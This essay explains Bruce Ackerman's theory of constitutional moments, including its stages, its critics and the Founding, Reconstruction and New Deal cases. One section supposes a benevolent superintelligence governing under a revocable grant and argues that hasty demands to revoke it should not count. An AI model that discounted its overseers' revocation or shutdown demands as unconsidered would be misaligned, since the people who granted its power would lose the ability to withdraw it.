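# Constitutional Moments and Higher Lawmaking as a Test of Considered Popular Will

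## What does it mean for a people, and not only its government, to decide?

In his theory of dualist democracy, developed since the early 1980s, the Yale legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that a democracy makes two kinds of decision. Elected officials make everyday decisions in the name of citizens who are mostly busy with other things. On rare occasions the people themselves decide, after years of argument in which an unusual number of citizens take part. Ackerman holds that the people's own decisions deserve more authority than their government's, and that a long and demanding public process makes it possible to tell the two apart. He drew the theory from the history of the United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, which ordinary statutes may not contradict.

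### Bickel's charge and Ackerman's answer

American courts may refuse to enforce a statute that conflicts with the Constitution. This power, called judicial review, is in tension with democracy because Supreme Court justices are unelected and hold office for life, yet can override an elected legislature. Alexander Bickel made the best-known version of this complaint in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). He wrote that a court that strikes down a statute thwarts the representatives of "the actual people of the here and now". Defenders of judicial review had long replied that judges enforce the will of the people who made the Constitution. Bickel thought that "people", in this use, was an abstraction that hid the fact that a court was overriding the current majority. He called this the countermajoritarian difficulty, and a generation of constitutional theorists tried to solve it.

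Ackerman (1984), in *The Storrs Lectures*, a series he had given at Yale Law School the previous autumn, proposed to "dis-solve" the difficulty instead. He began from something obvious. The Constitution has majorities behind it too, because representative bodies proposed and ratified the original text and every amendment since. Judges who enforce it against a new statute are therefore siding with one set of majorities against another, and the real puzzle is about time. Why should an earlier decision ever beat a later one? Ackerman took the puzzle seriously. A people that could not change its mind would be practising "ancestor worship, not democracy", he conceded, so other things being equal a court ought to follow the last word. He then set out the reasoning that he found underneath Bickel's charge:

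1. Other things being equal, courts should follow the latest law that an elected assembly has passed.
2. No decision of an elected assembly can have more democratic authority than a decision of another elected assembly at another time.
3. Other things are therefore always equal, and the latest law should always win.
4. Judicial review breaks this rule, so it is presumptively undemocratic.

The argument depends on its second step, which Ackerman rejects. If citizens sometimes think hard about a question and sometimes hardly notice it, two laws can both have majority support and still differ in how much they reflect the people's judgment.

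He found this idea in *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under the shared pen name Publius to win support for the proposed Constitution. In *Federalist 78* (1788), Hamilton argued that an agent's acts are void if they violate the terms of his commission, since otherwise the agent would be greater than his principal. Legislators are the people's agents, and the Constitution is their commission. When a statute conflicts with the Constitution, judges should therefore prefer "the intention of the people to the intention of their agents". Hamilton denied that this placed judges above legislators, because the people were above both.

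On Ackerman's account, a court that strikes down a statute may be protecting an earlier and more considered decision of the people against representatives who hold office for a few years. The judges also alert citizens that their representatives are attempting something unusual, and citizens can then decide whether they care enough to mobilise and change the Constitution themselves.

Much of this argument is old. Forbath (2000) points out in *Constitutional Dualism* that Hamilton had already justified judicial review as a way to enforce the people's will against errant representatives. Forbath counts as new Ackerman's candour about how often the great changes, including the Founding, broke the prescribed rules for amendment, and his claim that they still followed a pattern of unwritten rules.

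### Normal politics and higher lawmaking

Ackerman calls the everyday condition normal politics. Most citizens pay little attention, organised groups press their own interests, and officials decide. He does not blame anyone for this. He pictures a "private citizen" who would be devastated if a marriage failed but not if the wrong party won the next election, and who can still sincerely ask what is good for the country. A society of such people will suffer from apathy, ignorance and selfishness. Ackerman imagines a regime that tries to cure these problems by forcing every adult to discuss public affairs for an hour or two each day. He calls this coercive democracy and judges it far worse than the problems themselves. A constitution therefore has to allow for attention to politics to come and go.

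Nobody in office, therefore, can simply claim to be the people. Ackerman uses the rhetorical term synecdoche for the mistake of treating a part as the whole, as when a few hundred legislators vote and announce that the nation has spoken. He reads the American separation of powers as a guard against this mistake. The House, the Senate and the President each have reason to dispute the others' claims to represent the public, and together they make every such claim look doubtful.

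Higher lawmaking, which Ackerman also calls constitutional politics, is the demanding process by which a mobilised people changes its fundamental law. A constitutional moment is a period in which higher lawmaking succeeds. Despite its name, it can last for years. In *We the People: Transformations* (1998), Ackerman writes that the constitutional changes after the Civil War and the Great Depression each took a decisive decade, following a generation or more of agitation. These two periods and the Founding are the three great constitutional moments in his account of American history.

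Ackerman argues that citizens who spend most of their lives on other things can convince each other that they are serious on a particular occasion through what he calls differential sacrifice. A movement that sets out to change the fundamental law must spend years on the attempt, and in the meantime it passes up easier victories that it could have won through ordinary statutes. Its supporters can point to what they have given up to show their fellow citizens that, in his phrase, "This time, we really mean it!" Saying so is not enough, because every politician says it.

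Ackerman compares higher lawmaking to marriage. Without marriage, couples would still find ways to show their devotion, but they would lack a public act that exposes them both to serious consequences if they later behave as though they never meant it. Nobody thinks marrying proves that a couple has no mixed feelings, and Ackerman doesn't claim that higher lawmaking proves this about citizens. He remarks that if people could show pure motives directly, the whole process would be unnecessary.

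This is the most useful idea in the lectures for anyone who wants a test of popular will, because it replaces the question of what people feel inwardly with the question of what they were willing to sacrifice. But Ackerman concedes in a footnote that the credibility a movement earns this way may bring it gains in ordinary politics that match or even exceed what it gave up, in which case the sacrifice looks more like an investment. Sacrifice may show that people are serious, but it cannot by itself show that they have thought carefully, since zealots will give up a great deal for a belief they have never examined. For a judgment to count as considered, something must also expose the movement to the other side's case.

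### The three burdens

In *Foundations* (1991), the first volume of the series that grew out of the lectures, Ackerman says that any movement hoping to make supreme law in the people's name must meet three conditions. Its members must persuade an extraordinary number of citizens to take the proposal more seriously than they usually take politics. They must give their opponents a fair opportunity to organise. And they must win majority support as the proposal's merits are debated repeatedly in the assemblies and elections that serve for higher lawmaking.

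The burden of attention rules out change by stealth, which Ackerman describes in *We the People* as change "behind the citizenry's back". Because opponents get a fair chance to organise, zealots must answer them and persuade people who have heard both sides. Repetition takes time, so a surge of feeling that carries one vote may well be gone by the next. Ackerman builds these burdens into a sequence of stages, from a movement's first claim on public attention to binding law.

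None of this requires unanimity. Ackerman says the most a real movement can hope for is a grudging and often bitter admission that it has earned the right to speak for a majority of citizens on a few matters of principle. Once it has earned that right, its achievement stays in force after its supporters stop marching, and officials who want to undo it must take up the same burdens.

The burdens are also rather loosely defined. Ackerman attaches no figure to "an extraordinary number", and people who lose a constitutional struggle will rarely agree that they had a fair chance. *New Deals*, an admiring review of *Foundations* in The New Republic, accepts that ordinary and constitutional politics differ but argues that Ackerman draws the line between them too sharply, and suggests a continuum instead. The framers expected a good deal of public-spirited deliberation from ordinary representatives,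 which is partly why they chose large electoral districts and long terms of office, and why the first Congress refused to give voters a right to instruct their members. Citizens have also argued about fundamental principle on many more than three occasions.

This objection is more serious than its friendly tone suggests. If public engagement comes in degrees, a decision can be more or less the people's own, and anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer about whether the people decided has to choose a cutoff and defend it.

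### Two rival views

Dualism has a simpler competitor, which Ackerman calls "levelling" in the lectures and monism in his later work. For a monist, whoever wins a free and fair election speaks with the full authority of the people until the next election. The model is Britain, where a majority in the House of Commons can make almost any law it likes. Ackerman sees advantages in this view. It leaves people free to ignore politics, and it makes it hard for any clique to rule permanently, because even a frivolous electorate will eventually vote out the party in power.

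He objects that a monist cannot distinguish between elections by how voters made their choice. Suppose that in one election everybody chooses the candidate with the nicer smile, and that in another everybody chooses according to the candidates' positions on slavery. If both end fifty-one to forty-nine, the monist must treat them as the same. Monism also leaves private citizens unprotected while their attention is elsewhere. Full-time politicians can then rewrite the basic terms of public life with the people's complete authority, and it may be too late to undo the damage by the time anyone notices.

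Rights foundationalists object to dualism because they hold that certain rights stand above any popular decision, however careful. Fleming (1994), in *We the Exceptional American People*, examines Ackerman's reply that the American Constitution is "democratic first, rights-protecting second", meaning that judges protect a right because the people at some point enacted it. Ackerman's main evidence is a comparison with Germany, whose Basic Law places human dignity and the core of the democratic order beyond amendment by any majority. The American text has shielded only two things from amendment, the slave trade until 1808 and each state's equal vote in the Senate (unless the state consents to lose it). Americans could therefore repeal freedom of religion by the proper procedure, and a dualist would have to call the result valid law.

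Fleming thinks the test is rigged. A stubborn believer in popular sovereignty could claim that the people are sovereign in Germany too, since the Basic Law provided for its own replacement by a new constitution and so left a way around its permanent guarantees. A large and lasting majority can eventually remake any constitution, but that power does not settle where legitimate authority comes from. Fleming probably has the stronger argument, because a missing clause is weak evidence for a whole theory of legitimacy. Whoever is right about the American Constitution, dualists face the uncomfortable consequence that a movement can carry all three burdens and still do something unjust. Its success would be evidence that the people made the decision, but not that the decision was right.

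### Power lent to a superintelligence

Ackerman wrote about presidents, legislators and judges. The same problem appears in a hypothetical case involving a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence that far exceeds the ablest human beings in practically every field. Suppose that humanity has given a benevolent superintelligence the authority to govern, and that it governs well and for human good. Suppose too that humanity kept the right to revoke this authority. The people who granted it foresaw that they or their children might be tempted to revoke it rashly, perhaps in a panic after an accident or in anger at a sound but unwelcome decision. They wanted to keep the right and also to guard against using it badly.

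Hamilton's language of agency fits the grant, since humanity is the principal and the superintelligence is a deputy with only the powers in its commission. But the conflict is different. Hamilton's judges defend the people's considered decision against the people's agents, whereas here a crowd that claims to be the people opposes the people's own considered decision. The principle of the last word favors the crowd if its claim is true. Treating every loud demand as a revocation would let one bad week destroy an arrangement that took years to agree on, and under a benevolent ruler the loss could be very great. Yet if no demand ever counts, the right to revoke the grant is worthless and the deputy has become greater than its principal. Someone therefore has to be able to tell an impulse from a settled judgment, which people hold after hearing the opposing case and keep over time. A single vote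 is not enough to distinguish them, for the reason Ackerman gave against the monists: fifty-one to forty-nine looks the same whether the voters weighed the matter for years or were frightened on the morning of the poll.

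## What are the stages of higher lawmaking, and what does each one test?

A vote count does not show how voters made up their minds, so Ackerman looks at the years leading up to the vote. In *Foundations* he divides higher lawmaking into four stages: signaling, proposal, mobilised deliberation and ratification (which he calls codification there). A movement has to pass through the stages in order and can fail at any of them, and most movements never get past the first.

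Ackerman's sequence of stages is an unusual legal standard. Landry (1992), in *Ackermania!*, places it in the middle of a spectrum. At one end are theories like that of the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, in which a new legal order takes shape as its supporters gradually win people over. At the other end are exact rules such as Article V of the United States Constitution, under which two-thirds of both houses of Congress usually propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states ratify it. Ratification can be checked by counting states, but deciding whether a movement has passed Ackerman's stages requires historical judgment, and Landry doubts that the stages constrain that judgment very much.

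### Signaling

Many movements want to rewrite the fundamental law at any given time, and most citizens ignore most of them. In the signaling stage, one movement earns the standing to put its question at the centre of public debate. In *We the People*, Ackerman writes that ordinary Americans meet a politician's claim to a popular mandate with "incredulity, not commitment". A movement has to overcome that reaction through years of arguing and recruiting, most of it done by activists.

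Activists cannot finish the stage by themselves. In *The Living Constitution*, Ackerman (2007) uses the term institutional signal for the point when a major institution takes up a movement's agenda in a way that compels sustained attention from people of every political persuasion. That institution has usually been a President with a movement behind him, though in the civil rights era it was the Supreme Court. Rival movements then begin to mobilise as well, which is much of the signal's value, because opponents cannot contest a question they don't know is open.

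The signaling stage is meant to screen out a false popular will that rests on inattention. A movement fails at this stage if nobody outside it feels any need to respond, and it should also fail if it gets its way by stealth.

### Depth, breadth and decisiveness

Ackerman says a movement's support must be deep, broad and decisive. Torke (1993), in *"Grand Theory" and Constitutional Change*, places this test at the signaling stage, where a significant number of voters must change their whole approach to politics. No finished measure exists at that stage for voters to support, so the test makes more sense there as a demand that people take the question seriously. Landry asks only for a threshold level of support at signaling. In *We the People*, Ackerman applies the same three adjectives to what a movement has won by the end of its trial.

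Breadth is how many people support the movement, and depth is how seriously they have considered the question. Support often has one without the other, as when millions sign a petition after reading only the headline, or a few thousand activists give up their evenings for ten years. Decisiveness requires support clear enough to settle the matter, which even a broad and deep movement can lack if the opposition is equally broad and deep.

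Depth is the hardest of the three to define. Ackerman calls the vote that people cast in normal politics "soft", but during higher lawmaking, normally passive citizens argue, organise and put aside their other interests to a degree they themselves find extraordinary. He compares citizens with their own usual habits, so they need not become experts or full-time politicians. This keeps the demand realistic but makes the standard relative. Among people who had almost stopped paying attention to politics, a fairly modest rise in engagement might look extraordinary.

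Ackerman does not think decisive support requires a large margin. In *Constitutional Economics/Constitutional Politics* (1999), he concedes that only the New Deal movement won a substantial majority, and that even that majority was not very large. He thinks a slim majority probably supported the Fourteenth Amendment after the Civil War, and he is less sure that the Founders had a majority even of their narrow electorate. If these are his model cases, decisiveness must come mainly from repeated victories over determined opponents. Three narrow victories over a decade are stronger evidence of considered support than one comfortable victory, because chance and passing moods are less likely to explain all three. But if the same voters turn out for the same side each time, the victories may still show party loyalty more than reflection.

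### Proposal

Once a movement has won a hearing, its leaders, by now often in office, must put its demand into a definite measure that people can support or oppose. Until they do, the movement can grow by being vague. For example, citizens who want incompatible things could all applaud the imaginary speech that opens *We the People*. As American speakers have done for centuries, the speaker laments that the country is drifting and calls on the people to retake control of their government.

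The proposal stage is meant to screen out vagueness. Once the terms are written down, supporters find out whether they agree with one another, and opponents know what they have to argue against. The movement fails if its coalition breaks up over the details. It also fails, though less visibly, if it wins an election on slogans alone, because nobody can then say what the voters approved.

Ackerman allows the proposal to take forms other than a constitutional amendment. In *The Living Constitution*, he describes two that movements have used in modern America. A movement can pass landmark statutes that express its principles, as Congress did with the Social Security Act of 1935, or it can put judges on the Supreme Court who will write its principles into leading opinions. Appointing judges suits the purpose of this stage rather badly. Landry reports that Ackerman admits debate over a Supreme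 Court nominee is poorly focused compared with debate over the text of an amendment. Senators question a nominee about many subjects, and a judge may sit for decades and face cases that nobody anticipated. If this stage tests clarity, a movement that works mainly through appointments has passed a weaker test.

### Mobilised deliberation

In the third stage, supporters and opponents organise and debate the proposal. In Torke's summary, citizens mobilise while the institutions of government argue over whether the change is wise. The two debates influence each other. A public clash between Congress and the Supreme Court gives citizens something definite to discuss, and they can reward either side at the next election.

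The movement must face its critics. Ackerman notes in *We the People* that although Americans once called for national renewal in the language of Protestant Christianity, the constitutional system did not let movements "excommunicate nay-sayers in the name of a jealous God". This stage should screen out the false will that arises when people agree to a proposal because they have never heard a competent case against it.

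A movement can fail at the deliberation stage by losing the argument. Ackerman classes the "Reagan Revolution" of the 1980s as a movement that reached deliberation but lacked the popular support to go further. The process has still worked in such a case, because citizens who consider a proposal for years and reject it have also reached a judgment. *We the People* lists reaffirming the status quo among the ways Americans have answered calls for renewal.

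The more troubling failure occurs when a movement wins because its opponents could not organise. Under the conditions Ackerman sets in *Foundations*, that victory should not count, however large it is. An observer can check whether opponents had newspapers, money, candidates and seats in the legislature, but not whether voters listened to them. The stage secures the conditions for deliberation, but we can only infer that deliberation took place.

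### Ratification

Ratification turns decisive public support into binding law. Voters first elect the movement's candidates again, after the opposition has done its best to defeat them. Officials then give the result a legal form. Landry describes this as making the decision specific in its form and application, so that a judge who was not there can apply it to a dispute.

This stage is meant to screen out passing majorities. Ackerman expects a resisting Supreme Court to retreat eventually if a movement keeps winning elections on a strongly ideological platform. If the movement loses its hold on the presidency and Congress, its push for landmark laws will subside and the status quo will endure. A movement that wins one landslide after a national shock and then falls apart fails the test, even if it had overwhelming support when it won.

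Spacing the votes out gives tempers time to cool and also discourages politicians from backing changes for short-term party advantage. Ackerman makes this argument in defence of a reform that would require two referendums four years apart. Politicians can often see how a constitutional change would help their party this year, but they find it very hard to calculate their advantage over four or eight years. They are therefore unlikely to unite behind a proposal unless they believe that a serious movement will still be around to support it. Ackerman calls this a hypothesis. It is plausible, but less so where one party expects to stay in power for a long time.

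### The five-phase version

Ackerman later preferred five phases: signaling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating. He used them in earlier work and again in the Holmes Lectures at Harvard, which he published as *The Living Constitution*. The two versions correspond roughly as follows.

| *Foundations* (1991) | Holmes Lectures (2007) | What marks the step |
|---|---|---|
| Signaling | Signaling | A major institution takes up the movement's agenda |
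| Proposal | Proposing | The movement commits itself to a definite measure |
| Mobilised deliberation | Triggering | An event breaks the deadlock between the two organised sides |
| Ratification (codification) | Ratifying | Voters give the movement a further victory |
| Ratification (codification) | Consolidating | Courts, officials and former opponents accept the result |

The middle rows match only loosely, because public argument continues after the trigger until the ratifying vote, and often beyond. The later version also separates the voters' approval from the legal system's acceptance of it, which codification had combined. emptywheel's *This Is Not A Constitutional Moment*, a 2026 blog post, explains consolidation as the period in which court decisions and the routines of government departments incorporate the new principle. Consolidation is a useful addition because a law that the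 next government refuses to enforce, or that half the country still treats as a usurpation, is hardly a settled decision, even if voters backed it in two elections.

Triggering is less clear. Balkin, in *A Review of Bruce Ackerman's Holmes Lectures, "The Living Constitution", Part One*, takes the trigger to be an election, which for the civil rights era was Lyndon Johnson's victory in the 1964 presidential race. The emptywheel post treats the Civil Rights Act of that year as the trigger and Johnson's victory as the ratification. This disagreement matters to anyone applying the stages while events are still going on, because citizens who are voting to break a deadlock need to know that another vote must follow.

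Ackerman's theory requires some awareness of this kind. As *Ackerman's Higher Lawmaking in Comparative Constitutional Perspective* describes it, officials and the public recognise the pattern of conflict between institutions as peculiar to a change of constitutional regime. The paper also finds that critics have persuasively challenged Ackerman's evidence that political actors saw themselves as taking part in such a process. If they did not, the stages may describe what happened without having made anyone at the time aware of how much was at stake.

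### Movement, party, presidency

No law specifies how a movement gets from one stage to the next. Ackerman calls the usual route the movement-party-presidency pattern and traces it to Thomas Jefferson's victory in the election of 1800.

A movement, in his definition, is a large body of citizens who will put enormous time and energy into a new constitutional agenda. Most movements fail. A few form a new party or take over an old one, creating a movement-party, which includes politicians who regard their election as a popular mandate for fundamental change. If the movement-party wins the presidency, its leader can assemble a coalition in Congress to pass landmark laws and nominate sympathetic judges to the Supreme Court.

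The framers gave the President no role in amending the Constitution. They expected the people to speak through assemblies, and they designed the Electoral College partly to stop Presidents from claiming a popular mandate, because history had taught them to fear demagogues such as Caesar and Cromwell. Ackerman argues that later generations turned to the presidency because Article V requires the states to ratify amendments, while Americans have increasingly thought of themselves as one nation. Thirteen states can block an amendment, and by his count the thirteen least populous held about 4.5 percent of the population in 2006.

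The pattern is common but not required. The women's movement of the early twentieth century kept some distance from the parties, and the amendment guaranteeing women the vote was adopted through the ordinary Article V process.

The pattern also helps to explain why higher lawmaking takes about a decade once the long years of agitation are over. It cannot be much shorter because the movement has to win several elections that are two or four years apart, with time between them for opponents to regroup. It also cannot go on indefinitely. Ackerman says movement-parties are in "a race against time". Some of the problems that inspired the movement get solved and others disappear, while new ones arise that its ideas do not fit. Power corrupts some of its leaders, and the party starts to attract people who only want jobs. He calls this decline the normalisation of movement politics. A President's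 ability to act quickly gives the movement a chance to change the law before its supporters drift away.

The delay is supposed to show that public support will last, yet Ackerman also values the presidency because it lets a movement act before its support runs out. He does not entirely resolve this tension. A judgment could be sincere and carefully considered and still fade within fifteen years. Consolidation only partly settles whether such a judgment deserves to bind people for a century, since people may come to accept a law out of habit.

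Another worry is that the President may send the signal, endorse the proposal, claim the mandate and choose the judges who decide whether the resulting laws are valid. This concentration of roles is exactly what the framers feared in demagogues. In Ackerman's account, the safeguard is that other institutions can resist the President.

### Why resistance is part of the test

Ackerman calls the Supreme Court's defence of the people's earlier decisions its preservationist function. When a new movement arrives, the Court goes on doing its job, which now means striking down the movement's laws. Other branches can play the same part, as President Andrew Johnson did after the Civil War. Sandalow, in *Abstract Democracy*, a largely critical review, sets out how this resistance works in Ackerman's accounts of Reconstruction and the New Deal:

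1. One part of the national government proposes measures that conflict with the accepted understanding of the Constitution.
2. Another branch resists, and the two sides reach an impasse.
3. The reformers take the issue to the country at the next election.
4. They win, and return to threaten the resisting branch with removal from office or with the appointment of extra judges.
5. The resisting branch gives way, and its acquiescence completes the change.

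Resistance is useful at almost every step. It alerts the public, gives the opposing case a powerful official spokesman, and forces the reformers to go back to the voters when they would rather govern. Nobody knows whether a judge who resists is obstructing the people or protecting them until the voters have responded, and the judge may be acting in good faith. Sandalow, for example, regards the Supreme Court's attempt to limit federal economic regulation in the early twentieth century as a reasonable effort to carry on the framers' division of power between the nation and the states.

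In the 1999 article, Ackerman argues that defenders of the status quo always begin with overwhelming advantages in money and social respect, whatever the moral merits of the order they defend. If a movement keeps advancing despite their repeated efforts to stop it, he writes, that is "by itself a telling indication of civic seriousness".

This argument is good for the early years of a movement but weaker for the later years, when reformers hold the presidency and Congress and therefore control public money and government jobs. Robert Higgs, one of Ackerman's critics, dismissed Franklin Roosevelt's election victories as "de facto vote-buying" through New Deal benefits. Ackerman replies that Higgs is inconsistent because he does not view the Founders with the same suspicion, though their conduct was worse by almost any standard of legitimacy. Even if Higgs is inconsistent, that does not show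 that the benefits left voters' judgment unaffected.

The court's surrender at the end of the sequence is also ambiguous. A court that gives way after an election may have recognised the people's verdict or been frightened by the threat, or the President may have replaced its members. Balkin and Sanford Levinson favour the last explanation. In their rival theory, which they call partisan entrenchment, Presidents fill the courts with ideological allies, and the law changes once there are enough of them. Balkin acknowledges that this theory is less ambitious than Ackerman's. It explains why doctrine changes but is not meant to show that the change is legitimate. But if it explains the change as well as Ackerman's theory does, the court's retreat adds little evidence about the public's judgment. The series of elections that the movement won while the court was still resisting is better evidence.

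Stronger resistance to fundamental change prevents some errors but causes others, which Ackerman describes in statistical terms as false positives and false negatives. If change is easy, the system will sometimes recognize a popular mandate that doesn't exist. A majority facing a system that makes change hard may campaign seriously for years without altering what the government does. Ackerman warns that this can destroy public confidence, and he doubts that any formal system can avoid both errors.

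### Persuasion or bargaining?

Whether the four stages test judgment or only stamina depends on what citizens are doing when they argue. Ackerman disagrees on this point with constitutional economics, the school that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pioneered. Its members study a constitution as a contract among individuals who each pursue their own advantage. They treat unanimous consent as the ideal, because people will agree unanimously only to a change that leaves none of them worse off. In a 1999 article replying to several contributors to a symposium in that tradition, Ackerman traces the disagreement to three premises he rejects.

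One premise is that the existing distribution of property and power is a fair place to start. If it is, everyone should have a veto over changing it. Dennis Mueller, another critic, asked whether the North would have done better to pay Southern slaveholders for their slaves and so avoid the Civil War. Ackerman asks instead whether it was right for slaveholders to demand payment for human beings. The Fourteenth Amendment settled that question by forbidding any such compensation. A unanimity requirement would have let slaveholders veto the end of slavery.

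Ackerman also assumes that the voter is a private citizen, who cares about the good of the country as well as his own and believes he has a duty to put the country first when he votes. Constitutional economists instead model the voter as what Ackerman calls a perfect privatist, who asks only "what's good for me?" Since one vote hardly ever changes a result, they have trouble explaining what an individual gains by voting and why anyone does it.

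The remaining premise is about movements. Economists of this school have many terms for what goes wrong when people act together, including free-riding (enjoying a benefit without contributing to it) and rent-seeking (using politics to gain wealth without producing any). Ackerman complains that they have no comparable terms for a movement that tries to make government more just, so they assume its talk of the public interest must conceal somebody's private interest.

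These premises determine what deliberation can accomplish. A perfect privatist knows what he wants before the discussion begins. Opponents can pay him, threaten him or trade with him, and he may learn from them that a policy serves him worse than he thought. But they cannot convince him that his demand is unjust, because he never asked whether it was just. A private citizen, by contrast, can hear an argument and conclude that he was mistaken about what the country ought to do. Ackerman can therefore expect years of debate to produce a new public morality, whereas under the bargaining model, debate would produce a new deal among people with the same aims.

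Ackerman grants that every great movement mixes self-interest with public spirit. He also accepts that the economists describe much of normal politics accurately, and he invites them to help design better amendment procedures.

A successful movement's record does not by itself show which of the two pictures is right, because a coalition of perfect privatists with enough to gain might also campaign for ten years and win three elections. Ackerman's best evidence is that people vote, and that some give years to causes from which they could expect to gain very little. Neither makes much sense for a privatist. This suggests that many citizens care about more than their own advantage, but it is weaker evidence that they change their minds when the other side makes a good argument.

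## How did the stages run in the American cases?

Ackerman drew the stages from American history. In the Holmes Lectures, he uses the five-phase version and compares each episode with the ones before it, much as a common-law judge compares a new dispute with precedents. He expects considerable variation. The Founding produced a new constitution and Reconstruction produced amendments, while the two twentieth-century cases mainly produced statutes and judicial opinions.

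### The Founding

The thirteen states first joined under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781. Article XIII allowed a change only if Congress agreed to it and every state legislature then confirmed it, so any state could block reform. In 1782, Rhode Island blocked a national tax on imports by refusing to approve it.

In September 1786, delegates from five states met at Annapolis to discuss trade and called for a general convention. Congress endorsed the idea the next February, but only for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles. Fifty-five men met in secret in Philadelphia. Ackerman calls them revolutionary nationalists by comparison with the average citizen, since most had formed ties across the continent during the war and had been ready to die for the Union. In September 1787, thirty-nine of them signed a new Constitution. It would take effect among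 the ratifying states once nine had approved it, with special conventions deciding instead of the state legislatures.

Klarman (2011), in *The Founding Revisited*, says the Convention was illegal because the Articles required amendments to come from Congress and be ratified by all thirteen states. Ackerman is slightly more lenient and thinks lawyers can argue about whether the delegates had the right to propose a new constitution. The historian Julius Goebel defended the delegates by arguing that their real authority came from the states that sent them. But he admitted that three states, including Massachusetts and New York, had copied Congress's restriction into their instructions, that Delaware's instructions were even tighter, and that Rhode Island had sent nobody. The switch from ratification by thirteen legislatures to ratification by nine conventions has no such defence, and Goebel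 didn't offer one.

James Madison answered the charge of illegality in *Federalist 40*, which appeared in January 1788 while the states were still deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. He argued that Congress had given the delegates an end, a "firm national government" that could meet the country's needs, and a means, the revision of the Articles. If no revision could produce such a government, he reasoned, it made sense to give up the means rather than the end.

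Madison conceded that the Convention had departed from its instructions on ratification, but replied that it would be absurd to let one state decide the fate of the other twelve. His readers knew he meant Rhode Island. He also argued more generally that in great changes of government "forms ought to give way to substance". A whole people cannot spontaneously act together, he reasoned, so somebody has to begin with an informal and unauthorised proposal. In his view the Convention had only given advice, which would come to nothing if the people rejected it. If they approved it, their approval would wipe out the earlier irregularities.

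The argument rests heavily on that approval. The Convention had a better claim than plotters who seize a government, call their decrees advice and find a crowd to cheer them, because it submitted its text to voters and delegates it did not control, who could reject it. North Carolina and Rhode Island refused at first and were still outside the Union when President Washington and the First Congress began work in 1789. Ackerman thinks a unanimity rule would have delayed the campaign by a decade, perhaps forever. He compares the American case with the European Union's attempt at a constitution in the 2000s. Its drafters liked to invoke Philadelphia, but they kept the rule that every member state must agree, and the project stalled when French and Dutch voters rejected it.

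The Founders had succeeded in setting aside the law in the people's name, which raised the question of why the next group couldn't do the same to them. Ackerman describes two answers that revolutionaries commonly give. Under "permanent revolution", the leaders go on claiming to speak for the people without any need for legal forms, and treat their opponents as enemies of the revolution. Under "revolutionary amnesia", they forget how they came to power and insist that the law is the law. He reads *The Federalist* as offering a third answer, in which an irregular appeal to the people can outrank ordinary law, but only under well-defined conditions, which he tries to specify with his stages.

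The Founding fits the sequence fairly well. The signal came in 1786 and early 1787, and the proposal in September 1787. State after state then called a convention, which broke the deadlock over whether the nine-state procedure would be used. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788. North Carolina joined in November 1789 and Rhode Island in May 1790, which completed the consolidation, though Rhode Island ratified only after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

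### Reconstruction

Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 as the candidate of the Republican Party, a young party that wanted to stop the spread of slavery. His victory put that question before the whole country, and eleven Southern states seceded. In 1864, during the Civil War, Lincoln balanced his ticket by choosing a Southern Democrat, Andrew Johnson, as his running mate. When John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln in April 1865, Johnson became president. He opposed racial equality, and the Republicans in Congress were then preparing to advance it.

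According to Ackerman, these Republicans did not at first consider another amendment a high priority. The Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery in December 1865, and they planned to build on it with ordinary statutes. Johnson vetoed their bills, but Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1866 over his veto. It also passed a law that shrank the Supreme Court as justices left, so that he could not fill the vacancies with racial conservatives. In June 1866 it proposed the Fourteenth Amendment, which made everyone born in the United States a citizen (with narrow exceptions) and promised all persons the equal protection of the laws.

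The amendment became the Republicans' platform in that autumn's congressional elections. Johnson travelled the country urging voters to vote them out, and his allies organized as the National Union Party. The Republicans won easily. Ackerman treats this as the triggering election of Reconstruction, because a victory for Johnson's side would have ended the amendment's chances.

Ratification was much rougher because the Southern states refused to approve the amendment, which left it short of the three-quarters that Article V requires. Congress responded with the Reconstruction Act of 1867, which put most of the South under military authority, required new state governments chosen with the votes of Black men, and kept the Southern states out of Congress until they ratified. Ackerman points out that even representatives of the states that ratified early had to wait until enough other states had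 ratified to make up the three-quarters. He calls this requirement flatly unconstitutional, although the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar has defended the exclusion of the South's all-white governments as a way to guarantee republican government.

Johnson kept obstructing Congress until the House impeached him in February 1868. The Senate fell one vote short of removing him, but his resistance subsided. The amendment became law in July, and the Republican Ulysses Grant won the presidency in November.

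Consent given as a condition of readmission is poor evidence of what a state's people want. Ackerman's case has to rest mainly on Northern voters, who backed the Republicans in 1866, when the President campaigned against the amendment, and again in 1868. The Southern electorates behind ratification were broader in one respect than those behind the earlier rejection, because they included the Black men whom the old governments had shut out. But Congress had also excluded many former Confederates and made clear that it would accept only ratification.

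The Reconstruction movement passed the first four phases, but consolidation went badly. In Ackerman's view, the political effort of Reconstruction exhausted the Republicans and the public. In the *Slaughterhouse Cases* of 1873, the Supreme Court accepted the Fourteenth Amendment as law but read its promise of national citizenship so narrowly that it meant very little. In its later years, the Grant administration failed to enforce the rights of Black Southerners, and officials went on ignoring the new law for generations. By the start of the twentieth century, Black leaders could see the Reconstruction amendments only as "grim parodies of constitutional pretension".

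Ackerman also treats the use of formal amendments in this case as something of an accident. He argues that if Booth had not killed Lincoln, Lincoln would have signed the statutes and appointed justices to uphold them, and the Republicans would not have needed the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Nobody can test this claim, but he uses it to suggest that a people can make the same decision in different legal forms. His argument about the next case depends heavily on that idea.

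### The New Deal

In the early twentieth century the Supreme Court strongly protected private contracts. *Lochner v. New York* (1905), which struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, became the symbol of that approach. Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency in 1932, during the worst of the Great Depression, and in his first hundred days Congress passed laws that greatly expanded the federal government's role in the economy. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 recognised workers' right to bargain collectively, and union organisers soon marched with signs that read, "The President wants YOU to join a Union!"

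The Court resisted, striking down the Recovery Act in May 1935 and, in 1936, the main farm programme and a New York minimum-wage law for women. In *Law, politics, and the New Deal(s)*, Kalman describes a bench of four conservatives, three liberals and two justices in the centre, Charles Evans Hughes and Owen Roberts, whose votes usually decided such cases. On Kalman's account, Ackerman thinks the justices were doing their proper work as a preservationist institution. Many historians have instead treated the resistance as a waste of time.

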